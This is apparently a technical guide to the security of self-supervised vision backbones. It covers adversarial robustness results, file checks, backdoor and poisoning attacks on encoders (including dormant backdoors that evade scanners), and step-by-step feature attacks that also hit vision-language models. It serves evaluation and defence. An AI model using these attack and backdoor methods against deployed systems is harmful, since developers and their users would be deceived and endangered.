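Much of MoCo v3's advantage over the supervised model comes from its results against universal perturbations, where it averaged 47.8% and the supervised model 38.0%. Against changes computed for each image, the gap was only 2.6 points (34.0% and 31.4%).

The size of the allowed perturbation matters even more. Under a 20-step PGD attack at 0.25/255, MoCo v3, VICReg and Barlow Twins each kept 42.4% accuracy, BYOL kept 39.6% and the supervised model kept 35.3%. The other three models were near 26%. At 1/255, none of the eight models kept more than 1.5%.

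The families differ most at a budget of 0.25/255, but changes that small are possible only in laboratory tests because rounding removes them when the image is saved to an ordinary file. At the smallest budget that survives saving, the families differ by about one percentage point on ImageNet.

Adding attack steps lowers accuracy up to a point. At 1/255, Barlow Twins had 18.1% accuracy after one step, 1.5% after 20 and 1.2% after 40, which suggests that the attack had nearly converged by 20 steps. A comparison based only on FGSM, which takes a single step, would have made this backbone look much more robust than it is. Accuracy should not normally rise with more steps, but Çağatan and colleagues list 0.0% after 20 steps and 3.8% after 40 for the small DINO transformer, so at least one of those runs probably went wrong.

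Averages over many attacks need similar care. Changing a single pixel barely hurts any of the eight models, while an attack that searches for the smallest successful change, with no fixed budget, reduces all their scores to almost zero. Adding more attacks of either kind would shrink the differences between the models' averages without providing more information about the models.

The nine other datasets cover subjects such as aircraft, flowers and food. With a new linear head for each dataset, all seven self-supervised backbones had higher average accuracy under attack than the supervised one. On the object photographs of Caltech-101, MoCo v3 kept 17.2% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 1/255, while the supervised model kept 1.6%. Exceptions include CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the supervised model was the most robust of the eight against FGSM at 0.25/255.

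A backbone's relative drop on ImageNet was a good guide to its drop on these datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.93. After full fine-tuning, the correlation fell to 0.12 for perturbations computed per image but stayed at 0.88 for universal ones. These correlations cover only eight models, but a developer who plans to retrain the whole backbone shouldn't expect an ImageNet ranking to hold against per-image attacks.

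### Segmentation and detection

For segmentation, Çağatan and colleagues put the same decoder on every frozen backbone and averaged the results of seven attacks. On PascalVOC, the models lost between 73% and 78% of their scores. The supervised model lost the most there, but the least on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. The researchers suggest that the attacks mainly exploit the segmentation module, so the backbone matters less.

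The test may also have been unable to show much difference between the models. One of the seven attacks reduced every PascalVOC score to 0.04 or less out of 100, and another hardly changed any of them. Under PGD, which falls between those two in strength, the self-supervised models scored from 12.1 to 14.1 and the supervised one scored 10.5. That advantage is too small to keep a deployed system usable.

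The detection results are less uniform. On photographs of pedestrians, the frozen models lost 75% to 85% of their scores, with the supervised model in the middle at 79%. Most of the spread comes from one of the seven attack variants, under which DINO kept a score of 54.9 and SimCLR 6.8. On COCO, a more varied set of everyday scenes, the supervised model was clearly the weakest, losing 67% compared with 50% to 60% for the others. It was also the weakest on the pedestrian photographs when training updated the backbone. The self-supervised models' advantage therefore seems unreliable in detection rather than absent.

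### Why earlier studies reached other conclusions

In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO*, Rando, Naimi and colleagues (2022) compared DINO with supervised training using ViT-B, a transformer with about 85 million parameters, and found no significant difference in robustness. Gupta and colleagues concluded that contrastive training makes a network easier to fool than supervised training does.

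The raw measurements conflict less than these conclusions do. Three studies attacked some of the same kinds of model using PGD with a budget of about 0.25/255:

| Accuracy under attack (%) | Gupta and colleagues | Rando and colleagues | Çağatan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, ViT-B | 58.0 | 56.8 | 57.9 |
| Supervised, ViT-B | 59.6 | 47.7 | not tested |
| Supervised, ResNet-50 | 28.2 | 43.9 | 35.3 |

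The DINO figures agree to within about a point, while the supervised ones differ by as much as 16 points, most likely because "supervised" covers several public models with different training recipes. Details of the attacks may also contribute. DINO's apparent advantage at this budget depends on which supervised model it is compared with.

The ranking also depends on the perturbation budget. At 1/255, Gupta and colleagues measured 27.5% accuracy for the supervised ViT-B and 14.1% for DINO. At 0.03, just under 8/255, Rando and colleagues found that a single-step attack left the supervised model with 17.3% accuracy and DINO with 1.8%, while PGD left both below 1%. Among transformers, then, the supervised models did better at budgets an attacker could use, except when the attack was strong enough to defeat both.

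Architecture explains part of the disagreement about contrastive training. MoCo v3, a contrastive model, was the most robust ResNet-50 in the 2025 comparison. Gupta and colleagues tested it only as a transformer, and it kept just 2.4% under PGD at 1/255. Çağatan and colleagues saw the same weakness in the transformer version. DINO, however, was more robust as a transformer.

The averages for ResNets and transformers aren't strictly comparable, though. One universal attack left both ResNets near 68% accuracy but reduced every transformer to 0.1%, the rate of random guessing among 1,000 classes. Another seriously reduced the ResNets' accuracy but barely affected the transformers.

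A more controlled experiment also counts against contrastive learning. Gupta and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10's small images in three ways, with similar settings and five runs of each. They then attacked the networks with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, at a strength of 1/255. Accuracy under attack was 13.7% with self-supervised contrastive training, 18.6% with ordinary supervised training, and 24.3% with a contrastive loss that used the labels.

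The proposed cause is false negatives, such as photographs of two different cats that a contrastive loss pushes apart. If every image repels every other, each class spreads out and more images lie close to a boundary. The average distance between images of different classes was 1.98 times the distance within a class in the network trained with labels, and 1.19 times in the one trained without them. Detecting and removing likely false negatives closed up to 68% of the gap in robustness, which supports this explanation fairly directly.

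The explanation doesn't extend well to public backbones. Çağatan and colleagues measured the same kinds of distance in their eight models and found no meaningful correlation with robustness. They also tested three generations of MoCo, all contrastive, which lost 71%, 52% and 46% of their ImageNet accuracy. They attribute the improvement to extra modules in the later versions, although other parts of the recipe changed too. In *Adversarial Robustness of Self Supervised Learning Features*, Mehlman and Narayanan (2025) found contrastive features more resistant than supervised ones. False negatives probably do some harm, but the rest of the training recipe can outweigh that harm.

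### Resisting noise and resisting an attacker

In a comparison of large transformers, accuracy on corrupted images was a poor guide to accuracy under attack. In *Adversarial and Natural Corruption Robustness of Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Parmar trained linear heads on DINOv2's two largest models and on a large MoCo v3. On ImageNet images damaged by corruptions such as blur, noise and weather effects, the largest DINOv2 reached 78.7% and MoCo v3 48.8%. Under PGD at 1/255, DINOv2 still led, 12.1% to 6.0%. Under AutoAttack, the strongest attack, MoCo v3 led 3.9% to 3.3% at the same budget.

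Parmar also found that part of MoCo v3's weakness came from its classification head. Removing one normalisation layer, which rescales the features before classification, raised its accuracy under PGD from 6.0% to 11.3% and lowered its accuracy on clean images by less than two points. Removing the layer made the results worse for the DINOv2 models. A published robustness score therefore applies to a backbone and its head together, and a developer who builds a different head may get a different ranking.

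### Whether a larger backbone is safer

In classification, larger models do somewhat better at very small budgets. Çağatan and colleagues tested the running example's backbone, DINOv2's ViT-S, with a linear head for ImageNet. Its accuracy fell from 81.3% to 38.8% under PGD at 0.25/255, while the larger ViT-B's fell from 84.4% to 48.5%. Both were below 1% at 1/255. Rando and colleagues found the same pattern with the original DINO. ViT-S kept 49.6% and ViT-B 56.8% at the small budget, and neither kept any accuracy at 0.03.

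The robustness gained from larger models may not continue at the top of the size range. According to Parmar, DINOv2's two largest models behaved very similarly under attack. Pulfer and colleagues also found that attacks on a backbone's features remain effective across model sizes. A developer has little reason to choose a larger backbone for security.

### What a buyer can conclude

Pre-training method is a poor basis for choosing a secure backbone. In classification, MoCo v3, BYOL, VICReg and Barlow Twins are modestly harder to fool than the supervised ResNet-50, mostly with universal perturbations and very small changes. A developer could use this difference to choose between two otherwise equal ResNet-50s, but few would give up the better features of a newer model for it.

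Newer models aren't necessarily harder to fool. DINOv2's ViT-S is more accurate than the original DINO's on clean images, but Çağatan and colleagues measured its accuracy at 38.8% under an attack of size 0.25/255, compared with 51.0% for DINO. None of these comparisons included DINOv3, so its resistance to white-box attacks is an open question.

How easily a model is fooled can depend more on the task than on the model's family. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) reports that attacks on DINOv2-based detectors of synthetic images succeeded at most 62% of the time, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the system. The paper attributes this to the stability of DINOv2's features, but that stability is unlikely to be general, because DINOv2 fails almost completely under attack on ImageNet.

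A buyer should therefore choose a backbone for its performance on the intended task and assume that a white-box attacker can defeat it. The useful robustness test runs a many-step attack with a budget of at least 1/255 on the finished system, using that system's own head and images.

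## Downloading, checking and adapting a backbone

The backbone a developer downloads may not be the file its makers published, because anyone can retrain a public backbone and upload the result under a similar name. The main danger is a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular mark or pattern in an image, called the trigger. The backbone works normally on images without the trigger, but when the trigger appears, a system built on the backbone makes a mistake that the attacker chose in advance. A backdoor usually means that someone tampered with the model or its training data, whereas adversarial examples exploit weaknesses that exist even without tampering.

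### How a backbone comes to carry a backdoor

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) described the first attack that plants a backdoor in a self-supervised backbone. The altered backbone gives any image with the trigger nearly the same features as, for example, a stop sign, and leaves the features of other images almost unchanged. When a developer trains a head on clean, correctly labelled images, the head learns to label those features "stop sign", so it gives triggered images that label too.

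When Jia and colleagues built a traffic-sign classifier on a backdoored backbone, the trigger worked 99% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary images usually fell by less than one percentage point, so a normal accuracy test wouldn't reveal the backdoor. They also planted backdoors in copies of public backbones from Google and OpenAI. The attacker could be the original publisher or, more plausibly, a third party who downloads a clean backbone, alters it and uploads it again. This attack can't harm a developer who uses a clean file from an honest publisher.

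An attacker can also plant images in the training data without tampering with the model itself. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) tested this on models that, like CLIP, learn from captioned web images. With 300 poisoned images among 3 million (0.01%), the trigger worked about half the time when the model classified images by comparing them with written labels. Attacks meant to make the model mislabel one particular picture succeeded 40% of the time with only three poisoned samples. Earlier backdoor attacks on labelled datasets had typically needed to poison about 1% of the data.

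Captions make this attack easier because the attacker writes them, whereas without captions the attacker has to rely on the images alone. In *DEFUSE*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026) reproduced two attacks on a small label-free model by poisoning 650 images, about 0.5% of a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The triggers worked 51% and 87% of the time. This suggests that label-free training is harder to poison but not immune, although the models and datasets differ too much for a direct comparison.

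Some backdoors may occur without anyone planting them. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports that a birthday-cake picture in a web-scraped dataset acts as an accidental trigger. The effect also appeared in a public OpenCLIP model trained on a larger dataset from the same family. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, calls such cases natural trojans. They arise when a model learns a false shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker who finds one can use it like a planted trigger.

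### Checking the file

The easiest protection is to download from the organisation that trained the model. On a model-sharing site, this means checking the account name as well as the model name, because other accounts often host converted, compressed or retrained copies. Most of these copies are probably harmless, but using one means trusting its uploader as well as the original maker.

Developers can then use a checksum, a short code computed from all the bytes in a file, to confirm that the copy is exact. Changing even one weight produces a different code, so if the download's SHA-256 checksum matches the one the publisher lists, the two files are almost certainly identical. The reference checksum has to come from the original publisher, since a malicious uploader can publish a correct checksum for a malicious file. Developers should also record the checksum so that they notice if a later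 build of the product fetches a different file.

Downloaded model files can also carry ordinary malicious software. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has traditionally saved weights in Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions that run when a program opens the file. A safetensors file stores only arrays of numbers and a description of them, so opening it runs no code from the file. Recent versions of PyTorch also restrict, by default, what a pickle file can do. Some models come with their own Python code, which a developer needs to read before running, whatever format the weights are in.

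These checks can't detect a backdoor that was already in the publisher's original. A backdoor consists of ordinary weights, so a model that contains one can be stored in a safe file format and match the publisher's checksum. Reese and colleagues therefore recommend checking a model's origin, filtering incoming images and monitoring continuously.

### Scanning for a backdoor

Several early scanners inspected finished classifiers and could miss a backdoor in the backbone. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained three classifiers on one backdoored backbone and ran two such scanners on each. Both scanners detected the backdoor only in the house-number classifier, the only one whose task the attacker had targeted.

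DECREE, the scanner that Feng and colleagues proposed, inspects the backbone directly and needs no head or labels. It uses the fact that a trigger gives unrelated images nearly the same features. In a backdoored backbone, the average cosine similarity among 1,024 images rose from 0.24 to 0.99 when the researchers added the trigger. In a clean backbone, the same trigger raised it only from 0.22 to 0.29. The scanner doesn't know the real trigger, so it searches for one that would have this effect:

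1. Put a random pattern on a batch of images.
2. Compute the images' features and the average similarity between them.
3. Adjust the pattern until the similarity passes a set threshold, while covering as little of each image as possible.
4. Flag the backbone if the final pattern is unusually small.

The pattern's size is the deciding measure because a large enough pattern makes any backbone produce similar outputs for different images. A common rule is to flag the backbone if the pattern is smaller than 10% of the maximum possible size. Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 backbones and found it consistently accurate, but they assumed the attacker uses one fixed trigger that works on all kinds of images.

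*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) reports that DECREE caught BadEncoder in two types of backbone, with pattern sizes below 10%, but missed a newer backdoor. The newer backdoor's pattern sizes were 22% and 50%, close to those for clean backbones. It was also harder to notice in use. LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, performed so badly on ordinary images with a BadEncoder backbone that its users would have noticed a problem.

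In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) tested DECREE on another recent backdoor, and DECREE flagged none of the ten affected models. Neural Cleanse, an older scanner for classifiers, flagged one, but the attacker's class wasn't among the five classes it ranked most suspicious.

More specialised scanners can do better. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) describes a scanner for CLIP models that a developer has adapted by prompt tuning, which trains a small set of inputs and leaves the main weights unchanged. The scanner found 94% of the backdoored models using 1,000 unlabelled images, but it produced false alarms and did worse when the classes were very similar. When Jin and colleagues adapted it to their attack, it flagged all five affected CLIP models. It works only for CLIP, so it wouldn't help someone using DINOv2.

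Reese and colleagues reached a similar view after several years of competitions between detection methods. Searching for a trigger, as DECREE does, was arguably the most successful approach, especially for larger models. Looking for statistical oddities in the weights was faster but much less effective on large networks. Methods developed for one kind of AI often failed on another.

A developer can also check each image for a trigger as it arrives. Chen and colleagues' method uses an image generator to draw a picture from the backbone's features, then measures how well the drawing matches the original. If a photograph of a dog produces a drawing of a banana, the photograph probably contains a trigger. Across seven attacks, the method found between 76% and 98% of triggered images. It did much worse when only 1% of the images contained a trigger and it could discard at most 10% of all images.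 Under those conditions, it found 39% of the triggered images from the BadEncoder attack. Training an extra classifier with the help of 10,000 clean images raised this to 99.9%.

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers an image patch by patch and tracks how its features change. The features of a clean image usually change gradually, while those of a triggered image barely change until the covering disables the trigger, then change abruptly. The method caught 83% to 97% of triggered images, depending on the attack, but also flagged 17% to 28% of clean ones.

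Suppose that 10 of 10,000 incoming images contain a trigger. At the rates Huang and colleagues measured for a CLIP transformer, the filter would catch nine or ten of them and reject about 2,570 clean images. That many false alarms would be hard to tolerate in most products. The filter might suit a system in which a person can review each rejected image, but not one that has to answer every user immediately.

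### Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor

Fine-tuning the whole backbone on clean data removes some backdoors. Jin and colleagues cite a 2019 attack whose success rate fell from 99% to 0% when the developer fine-tuned all the layers. Their own attack instead plants a backdoor that stays dormant in the published file until a developer fine-tunes the backbone on clean images. In a ResNet-50 adapted to classify aerial scenes, the trigger worked on 0.01% of images before fine-tuning and 87% afterwards.

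The attack was weaker on DINOv2 but still serious. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored copy of the model to find tumours in tissue images, and it reached 99.3% accuracy on clean images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Adding the trigger switched the answer to "no tumour" for 40% of the images that showed a tumour. On aerial scenes, the trigger switched 40% of images from other classes to "parking lot".

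This attack is limited because the attacker has to foresee what the developer will use the backbone for. In a test with digits, the trigger switched 45% of images when the developer's task matched the attacker's guess, but only 0.04% when the developer fine-tuned on a different set of digits with the same labels. A general-purpose backbone with thousands of unknown users is therefore a less convenient target than one advertised for a narrow field such as pathology.

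Attempts to clean the model helped only partly. Removing neurons that stay inactive on clean images reduced the attack's success rate after fine-tuning from 87% to 60%. MIMIC, which retrains the backbone with guidance from a clean one, brought the rate below 4%, but further fine-tuning on clean images raised it again, in one case to 47%.

Repair is more reliable when the defender knows the trigger. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, train a backdoored CLIP model a little further on about 2,000 triggered images, which strengthens the backdoor. The change in the weights shows which direction the backdoor lies in, and the defender then moves the original weights the opposite way:

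θ(repaired) = θ − α · ( θ(strengthened) − θ )

Here θ stands for the backdoored model's weights, and α sets the size of the correction. On average, the correction removed 99% of the backdoor and kept 96% of the accuracy on clean images. In one ImageNet test, the trigger's success rate fell from 93.6% to 2.0% and accuracy fell from 67.2% to 63.9%.

If the defender doesn't know the trigger, a scanner has to reconstruct it first. Abdelraheem and colleagues report good results with this approach too, but it would probably work poorly on a dormant backdoor. The pattern DECREE reconstructed from one of the dormant models looked nothing like the real trigger.

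Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor completely and be sure the model is clean. A developer who suspects a copy should therefore replace it with the publisher's original instead of repairing it. If the original is also suspect, a different backbone is safer.

### What each way of reuse leaves unchanged

Once the developer trusts the file, they decide how much of the backbone to change. The table gives the sizes for the ViT-S in the running example, taking it to have 21 million weights.

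| Way of reuse | Newly trained weights | What stays identical to the public file |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour search | 0 | All weights |
| Linear head, 20 classes | 7,700 | All weights |
| Linear segmentation head, 21 classes | 8,085 | All weights |
| LoRA, rank 8, queries and values | 147,456 (0.7% of the backbone) | All original weights, unless merged |
| Frozen backbone in a small robot model | About 370,000 | All weights |
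| Retraining the last two layers | About 3.6 million (17%) | The first ten layers |
| Full fine-tuning | 21 million | The design, but usually not the weights |
| Distillation into a new network | The whole new network | Usually nothing |

Nearest-neighbour search, the method used in Kargın's test with bronze dwarfs, needs no training. The whole model is public, so an outsider lacks only the reference images the system searches.

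For segmentation, a linear head scores each patch token separately, which gives a 16 × 16 grid of labels that software enlarges to the size of the image. With the 20 PascalVOC classes and one for the background, the head has 384 × 21 weights and 21 biases.

Heads for detailed outputs can be far larger. *Unlocking the Potential of Vision Foundation Models for Multi-Task Dense Prediction* (Zhuge, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles several such tasks at once, including segmentation and depth estimation, on a frozen DINOv3. For indoor scenes, it had 45 million trainable weights, including small additions inside the backbone. That is more than twice as many weights as a whole ViT-S has, so the private part of a system isn't always small, even when the backbone is frozen.

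LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weights and adds a small trainable correction to selected weight matrices. If W is an original matrix, the adapted system uses

W′ = W + s · B A

where A and B are two thin matrices and s is a fixed scale. In a ViT-S, W has 384 × 384 entries. At rank 8, A and B have 384 × 8 entries each, or 6,144 together. Each of the 12 layers has one matrix for queries and one for values, which transformers use to exchange information between patches. Adapting both in every layer takes 24 × 6,144 = 147,456 weights. Zhuge and colleagues also adapted the keys and the output of each attention step, which would double the total for a ViT-S.

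Developers often merge the correction into W before shipping to make the system faster. The shipped file then differs from the public one in 24 whole matrices, or about 17% of the weights, even though training adjusted only 0.7% as many numbers as the model has weights. The features differ from the public ones whether or not the developer merges the correction.

Partial fine-tuning retrains some layers and freezes the rest. For example, a common method for finding new categories in unlabelled photographs retrains only the last layer of a DINO backbone. Retraining the last two of a ViT-S's 12 layers would also change about 17% of the weights, but the first ten layers would produce exactly the same values as in the public model. With merged LoRA, the values differ from the first layer onward.

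Depth Anything, a popular family of models that estimate distance from a single photograph, was made by fully fine-tuning DINOv2. Distillation, which Meta used to make its small DINOv2 and DINOv3 models, produces a network that can behave like its teacher without sharing any of its weights. *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (Zeng and She, 2026) mentions Theia, which combines eight backbones useful for robots into one.

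Vision-language and robot models use backbones to process images. LLaVA-1.5 connects a frozen CLIP backbone to a language model. The robot model OpenVLA combines features from SigLIP and DINOv2, but both backbones were trained further. A small component called a projector converts the visual features to the language model's input size.

Zeng and She replaced the backbones of two robot models and trained only the projector. To fit the small DINOv2 to SmolVLA, a robot model with 450 million parameters, the projector needs 384 × 960 weights and 960 biases. SigLIP gave the lowest error on SmolVLA in both sets of tasks, but on the larger π0.5, DINOv2 did better on one set. Developers therefore can't assume the best backbone for a small robot model is also the best for a large one.

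How much a backbone's weights change during adaptation is only a rough guide to security, because an attack can still transfer to a system whose weights differ from the public ones.

### Finding out which backbone a product uses

Documentation is often the easiest way for an outsider to identify a backbone. Research papers, model cards and configuration files regularly name it, as with the robot models that Zeng and She studied. Companies may disclose less about their commercial products, but a technical blog post or conference talk can be enough.

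A name doesn't always identify the exact weights. The "CLIP" model that Jin and colleagues used in their experiments was a version further trained on ImageNet, as its full file name shows. Someone who read only "CLIP" and downloaded OpenAI's original would get a different model. Documentation can also be out of date if the developer has since replaced the backbone.

Licence notices are usually more dependable, but they aren't always present. DINOv2's Apache 2.0 licence requires anyone who distributes the weights to include a copy of the licence and keep existing notices. An app that contains the model should therefore come with both, although the notices may not include the model's size or version. A company that runs the model on its own servers doesn't distribute the weights, so it doesn't have to do this.

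If the model runs on a customer's device, an auditor with permission to inspect the weights stored there can compare them with public files. An exact match across millions of weights establishes which public backbone the model uses. After compression or fine-tuning, the weights no longer match exactly, but they may still be close enough to show where they came from.

An outsider who can only send images to a product and see the results can try to identify its backbone by behavioural fingerprinting, which compares the product's responses with those of candidate backbones. This should be fairly reliable if the product returns raw features, because an unaltered backbone will give almost exactly the same numbers as the public copy. The length of the feature vector alone is weak evidence, since the ViT-S versions of DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3 all output 384 numbers per token.

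Labels contain much less information. Two good backbones give the same label to most ordinary photographs, and the head also affects the label. A distilled model's labels may resemble its teacher's, and a heavily fine-tuned model's labels may no longer resemble its source's. Matching labels are therefore a clue to the backbone's family, but a mismatch doesn't rule that family out.

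## Testing a system with attacks on the backbone's features

An evaluator who knows which public backbone a system uses can test the system without seeing its head. The evaluator runs a feature attack, which changes an image slightly so that the backbone's features move as far as possible from their original values, and then compares the system's answers for the original and changed images. The attack uses no labels and no head, so one changed image can test a classifier, an image search and a captioning system built on the same backbone.

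### The loss and the loop

Pulfer and colleagues use the cosine similarity between the features of the changed image and those of the original, after subtracting an average from both:

L(x′) = cos( f(x′) − μ, f(x) − μ ), where cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here f is the backbone, x the original image, x′ the changed image and μ the average feature vector over many images. The loss is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The attack drives it down while keeping every colour value within the budget:

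1. Run a set of ordinary images through the public backbone and average their features to get μ.
2. Compute the features of the test image, subtract μ and store the result.
3. Add a small random change to the image.
4. Compute the features of the changed image, subtract μ and take the cosine similarity with the stored vector.
5. Take one step of projected gradient descent, this time moving the pixels to lower the similarity, and return to step 4 for a fixed number of rounds.
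6. Save the image as an ordinary file, reload it and give it to the finished system.

The random change in step 3 matters because the similarity is at its maximum at the original image, so the gradient there is zero and gives no direction. The published pseudocode starts from the unchanged image, where only rounding errors could start the search. Pulfer and colleagues ran 50 rounds with a budget of 8/255 and compared attacks at an image quality of 40 decibels.

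A little algebra shows why reversing the features defeats a linear head. Write z for the image's features after subtracting μ. The head's score for class k is then

score(k) = [ w(k) · μ + b(k) ] + w(k) · z

The bracket is the same for every image, so only the last term depends on what is in the picture. If the attack brings the cosine similarity to −1, z becomes −c·z for some positive number c, and the last term changes sign for every class. The class with the highest value of this term now has the lowest, so the label changes unless the bracket strongly favours the correct class. At a similarity of 0, the label may stay the same even without a strong contribution from the bracket.

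### Why the features need centring

Subtracting the average vector μ, or centring, matters when all of a backbone's feature vectors point in roughly the same direction. Suppose μ is (10, 0), the original image gives (10, 1) and the changed image gives (10, −1). The attack has reversed everything that distinguished the image from the average, but the plain cosine similarity falls only from 1 to 0.98. After centring, the vectors are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the similarity is −1.

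Pulfer and colleagues found average vectors far from zero in several backbones, including DINO's ViT-B. Centring had only a small measured effect, although they describe it as necessary. On ten easy ImageNet classes, the attack reduced a masked autoencoder's accuracy to 6.2% with centring and 9.2% without it. For DINOv2's ViT-B, the figures were 0.2% and 0.4%. Centring is worth including because it takes little extra work, but a test without it would still have shown that all four backbones they compared were vulnerable.

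### Which tokens to attack

The evaluator has to choose whether to disturb the class token, the patch tokens or both. Pulfer and colleagues compared the choices on the running example and on the same frozen backbone with a segmentation head:

| Attack | Classification accuracy (%) | Segmentation score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Feature attack, class token | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Feature attack, patch tokens | 0.1 | 11.6 |
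| Feature attack, both | 2.0 | 13.3 |
| Task-specific attack on classification | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| Task-specific attack on segmentation | 40.6 | 9.2 |

(In the same paper's comparison with ordinary image edits, the segmentation attack left a score of 11.8.)

Disturbing the patch tokens worked best for both classification and segmentation, and was nearly as effective as the attacks that used the heads. It also transferred between tasks better than the segmentation attack, which left four in ten images correctly classified. In one photograph of a bus, the segmentation attack left the label unchanged, while the patch-token attack changed it to "bottle".

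To compare tasks with different scores, Pulfer and colleagues define relative efficiency, the damage from a feature attack as a percentage of the damage from the task-specific attack:

η = 100 × [ score(feature attack) − score(no attack) ] / [ score(task-specific attack) − score(no attack) ]

The class-token attack on classification caused 100 × (7.9 − 96.3) / (0.0 − 96.3), or 92%, of the drop in score caused by the task-specific attack. For the patch-token attack on segmentation, the figure is 97%. On the larger ViT-B, the patch-token attack reached 102% for segmentation, lowering the score to 7.5, compared with 8.9 for the task-specific attack. The task-specific attack is therefore a strong reference but not the worst case, since an attack that doesn't use the head can do more damage.

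### Which layer to attack

The evaluator can also measure the features at an earlier layer. Pulfer and colleagues attacked each of the 12 layers of the ViT-S in turn. The table shows the remaining classification accuracy for five of them:

| Layer attacked | Class token (%) | Patch tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5 | 49.9 |
| 3 | 27.1 | 18.7 |
| 6 | 91.1 | 60.7 |
| 9 | 38.5 | 5.8 |
| 12 (last) | 7.5 | 0.1 |

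When the system uses an exact copy of the backbone, the last layer is the natural one to attack because it supplies the head's input. It is harder to explain why attacks on the middle layers are weak, and Pulfer and colleagues leave that question open. When the system's backbone may differ from the public file, other researchers have preferred to attack all the layers or only the first, for reasons that depend on how the backbones differ.

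A tester can also attack the attention matrix, which records how much each patch draws on every other patch. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) multiply each attention value for the changed image by the corresponding value for the original and minimise the average product, so that patches stop drawing on the places that mattered before. They compared this with an attack on the output features, which they call embeddings.

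Whether attacking features or attention worked better depended on the task. For ImageNet-style classification with a budget of 2/255, attacking a ViT-B's features fooled it on 97.9% of images, compared with 86.4% for attacking its attention. Attacking attention worked better for tasks that depend on location. At 8/255, the ADE20K segmentation score of a DINOv2 ViT-S fell from 42.0 to 2.6 under the feature attack and to 0.8 under the attention attack. The attention attack was also stronger on captioning. An attack that combined both losses usually came close to the stronger single attack, so it is a sensible default for an evaluator who doesn't know the task.

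The attention attack was nearly as effective as task-specific attacks except on depth estimation. It raised the ViT-S system's depth error from 0.49 to 1.50, while an attack made for depth raised it to 2.60. By Pulfer and colleagues' formula, the attention attack's relative efficiency was 48%. Testing a depth system only through its backbone would therefore underestimate its weakness.

### Results in search, captioning and question answering

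Image search should be especially vulnerable because it compares features directly, with no head that could filter out part of the change. Pulfer and colleagues tested DINOv2 on photographs of Oxford buildings, using a score out of 100 that is higher when the correct images appear first. On the easy queries, the attack reduced ViT-S's score from 82.1 to 0.6. The largest model, ViT-G, fell from 85.2 to 7.4, which is slightly better but still too low for usable search.

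A feature attack reduced CLIP's accuracy at matching images to written labels from 56.0% to 0.03% on ImageNetV2, a newer set of test photographs for the ImageNet classes. The attack used only CLIP's image encoder and no labels.

Pulfer and colleagues also attacked PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images and writes captions. It joins a SigLIP encoder to the language model Gemma. The attack computed gradients through the encoder alone, so it didn't need to run the much larger language model. Captions are scored with CIDEr, which measures how closely they match captions written by people.

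| Image quality | Average change (levels of 255) | Caption score | Number questions (%) | Yes/no questions (%) | Other questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 131.4 | 72.5 | 95.9 | 76.9 |
| 45 decibels | 1.4 | 33.0 | 50.6 | 83.4 | 53.4 |
| 40 decibels | 2.6 | 16.4 | 38.7 | 76.0 | 41.6 |
| 35 decibels | 4.5 | 3.6 | 25.6 | 67.5 | 28.5 |

Captioning failed first. For a photograph of three dogs sniffing the ground near a fire hydrant, the model wrote that a cat was eating a dead mouse on a table. Question answering held up better, partly because the question contains information. A model can answer about half of yes/no questions correctly without using the picture, so a score of 67.5% is much closer to failure than it looks. An evaluator should compare each score with what the system achieves when the image is blank or unrelated.

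*Dithering Defense* (2026), which studies a method for protecting vision models, provides a ready-made set of tasks for evaluators. It tests DINOv2's ViT-S and PaliGemma on the same kinds of task, adds depth estimation, and has public code.

### From CLIP's users to current vision-language models

In *As Firm As Their Foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) used only the features of one public CLIP encoder to disrupt more than 20 systems for segmentation, object detection, captioning and question answering.

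The attack's loss sums the cosine similarity, without centring, between the original and changed versions of every token at every layer. Treating each patch separately spreads the damage over the whole image, which helps when the evaluator doesn't know which part the task depends on. The attack ran for 250 rounds at 8/255 and randomly resized the image at each round.

The effect was largest in systems that label every region. SAN, a segmentation system built on a CLIP encoder of the same size, fell from a score of 54.1 to 6.1. A conventional attack, computed using a different segmentation system's head and labels, lowered SAN's score to 35.0. In object detection, the best version of the attack left the detector with 29% of its original performance on classes it had trained on and 14% on new classes. Hu and colleagues attribute the larger drop on new classes to the detector's greater reliance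 there on what CLIP had learned.

Question-answering systems kept about 67% of their original scores on average. Hu and colleagues suggest that these systems often exploit patterns in the wording of questions, so damaged visual features lower their scores less. The captioning and question-answering systems also used different CLIP encoders from the one under attack, so these figures also reflect how well the attack transfers between encoders.

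The attack was weaker when Hu and colleagues replaced cosine similarity, which compares the direction of features, with the ordinary distance between them, and SAN kept a score of 34.3. CLIP's training loss also uses cosine similarity, which may be why direction carries so much of the meaning in its features. With encoders trained for classification, the advantage of the cosine loss shrank from 23 points to about 11.

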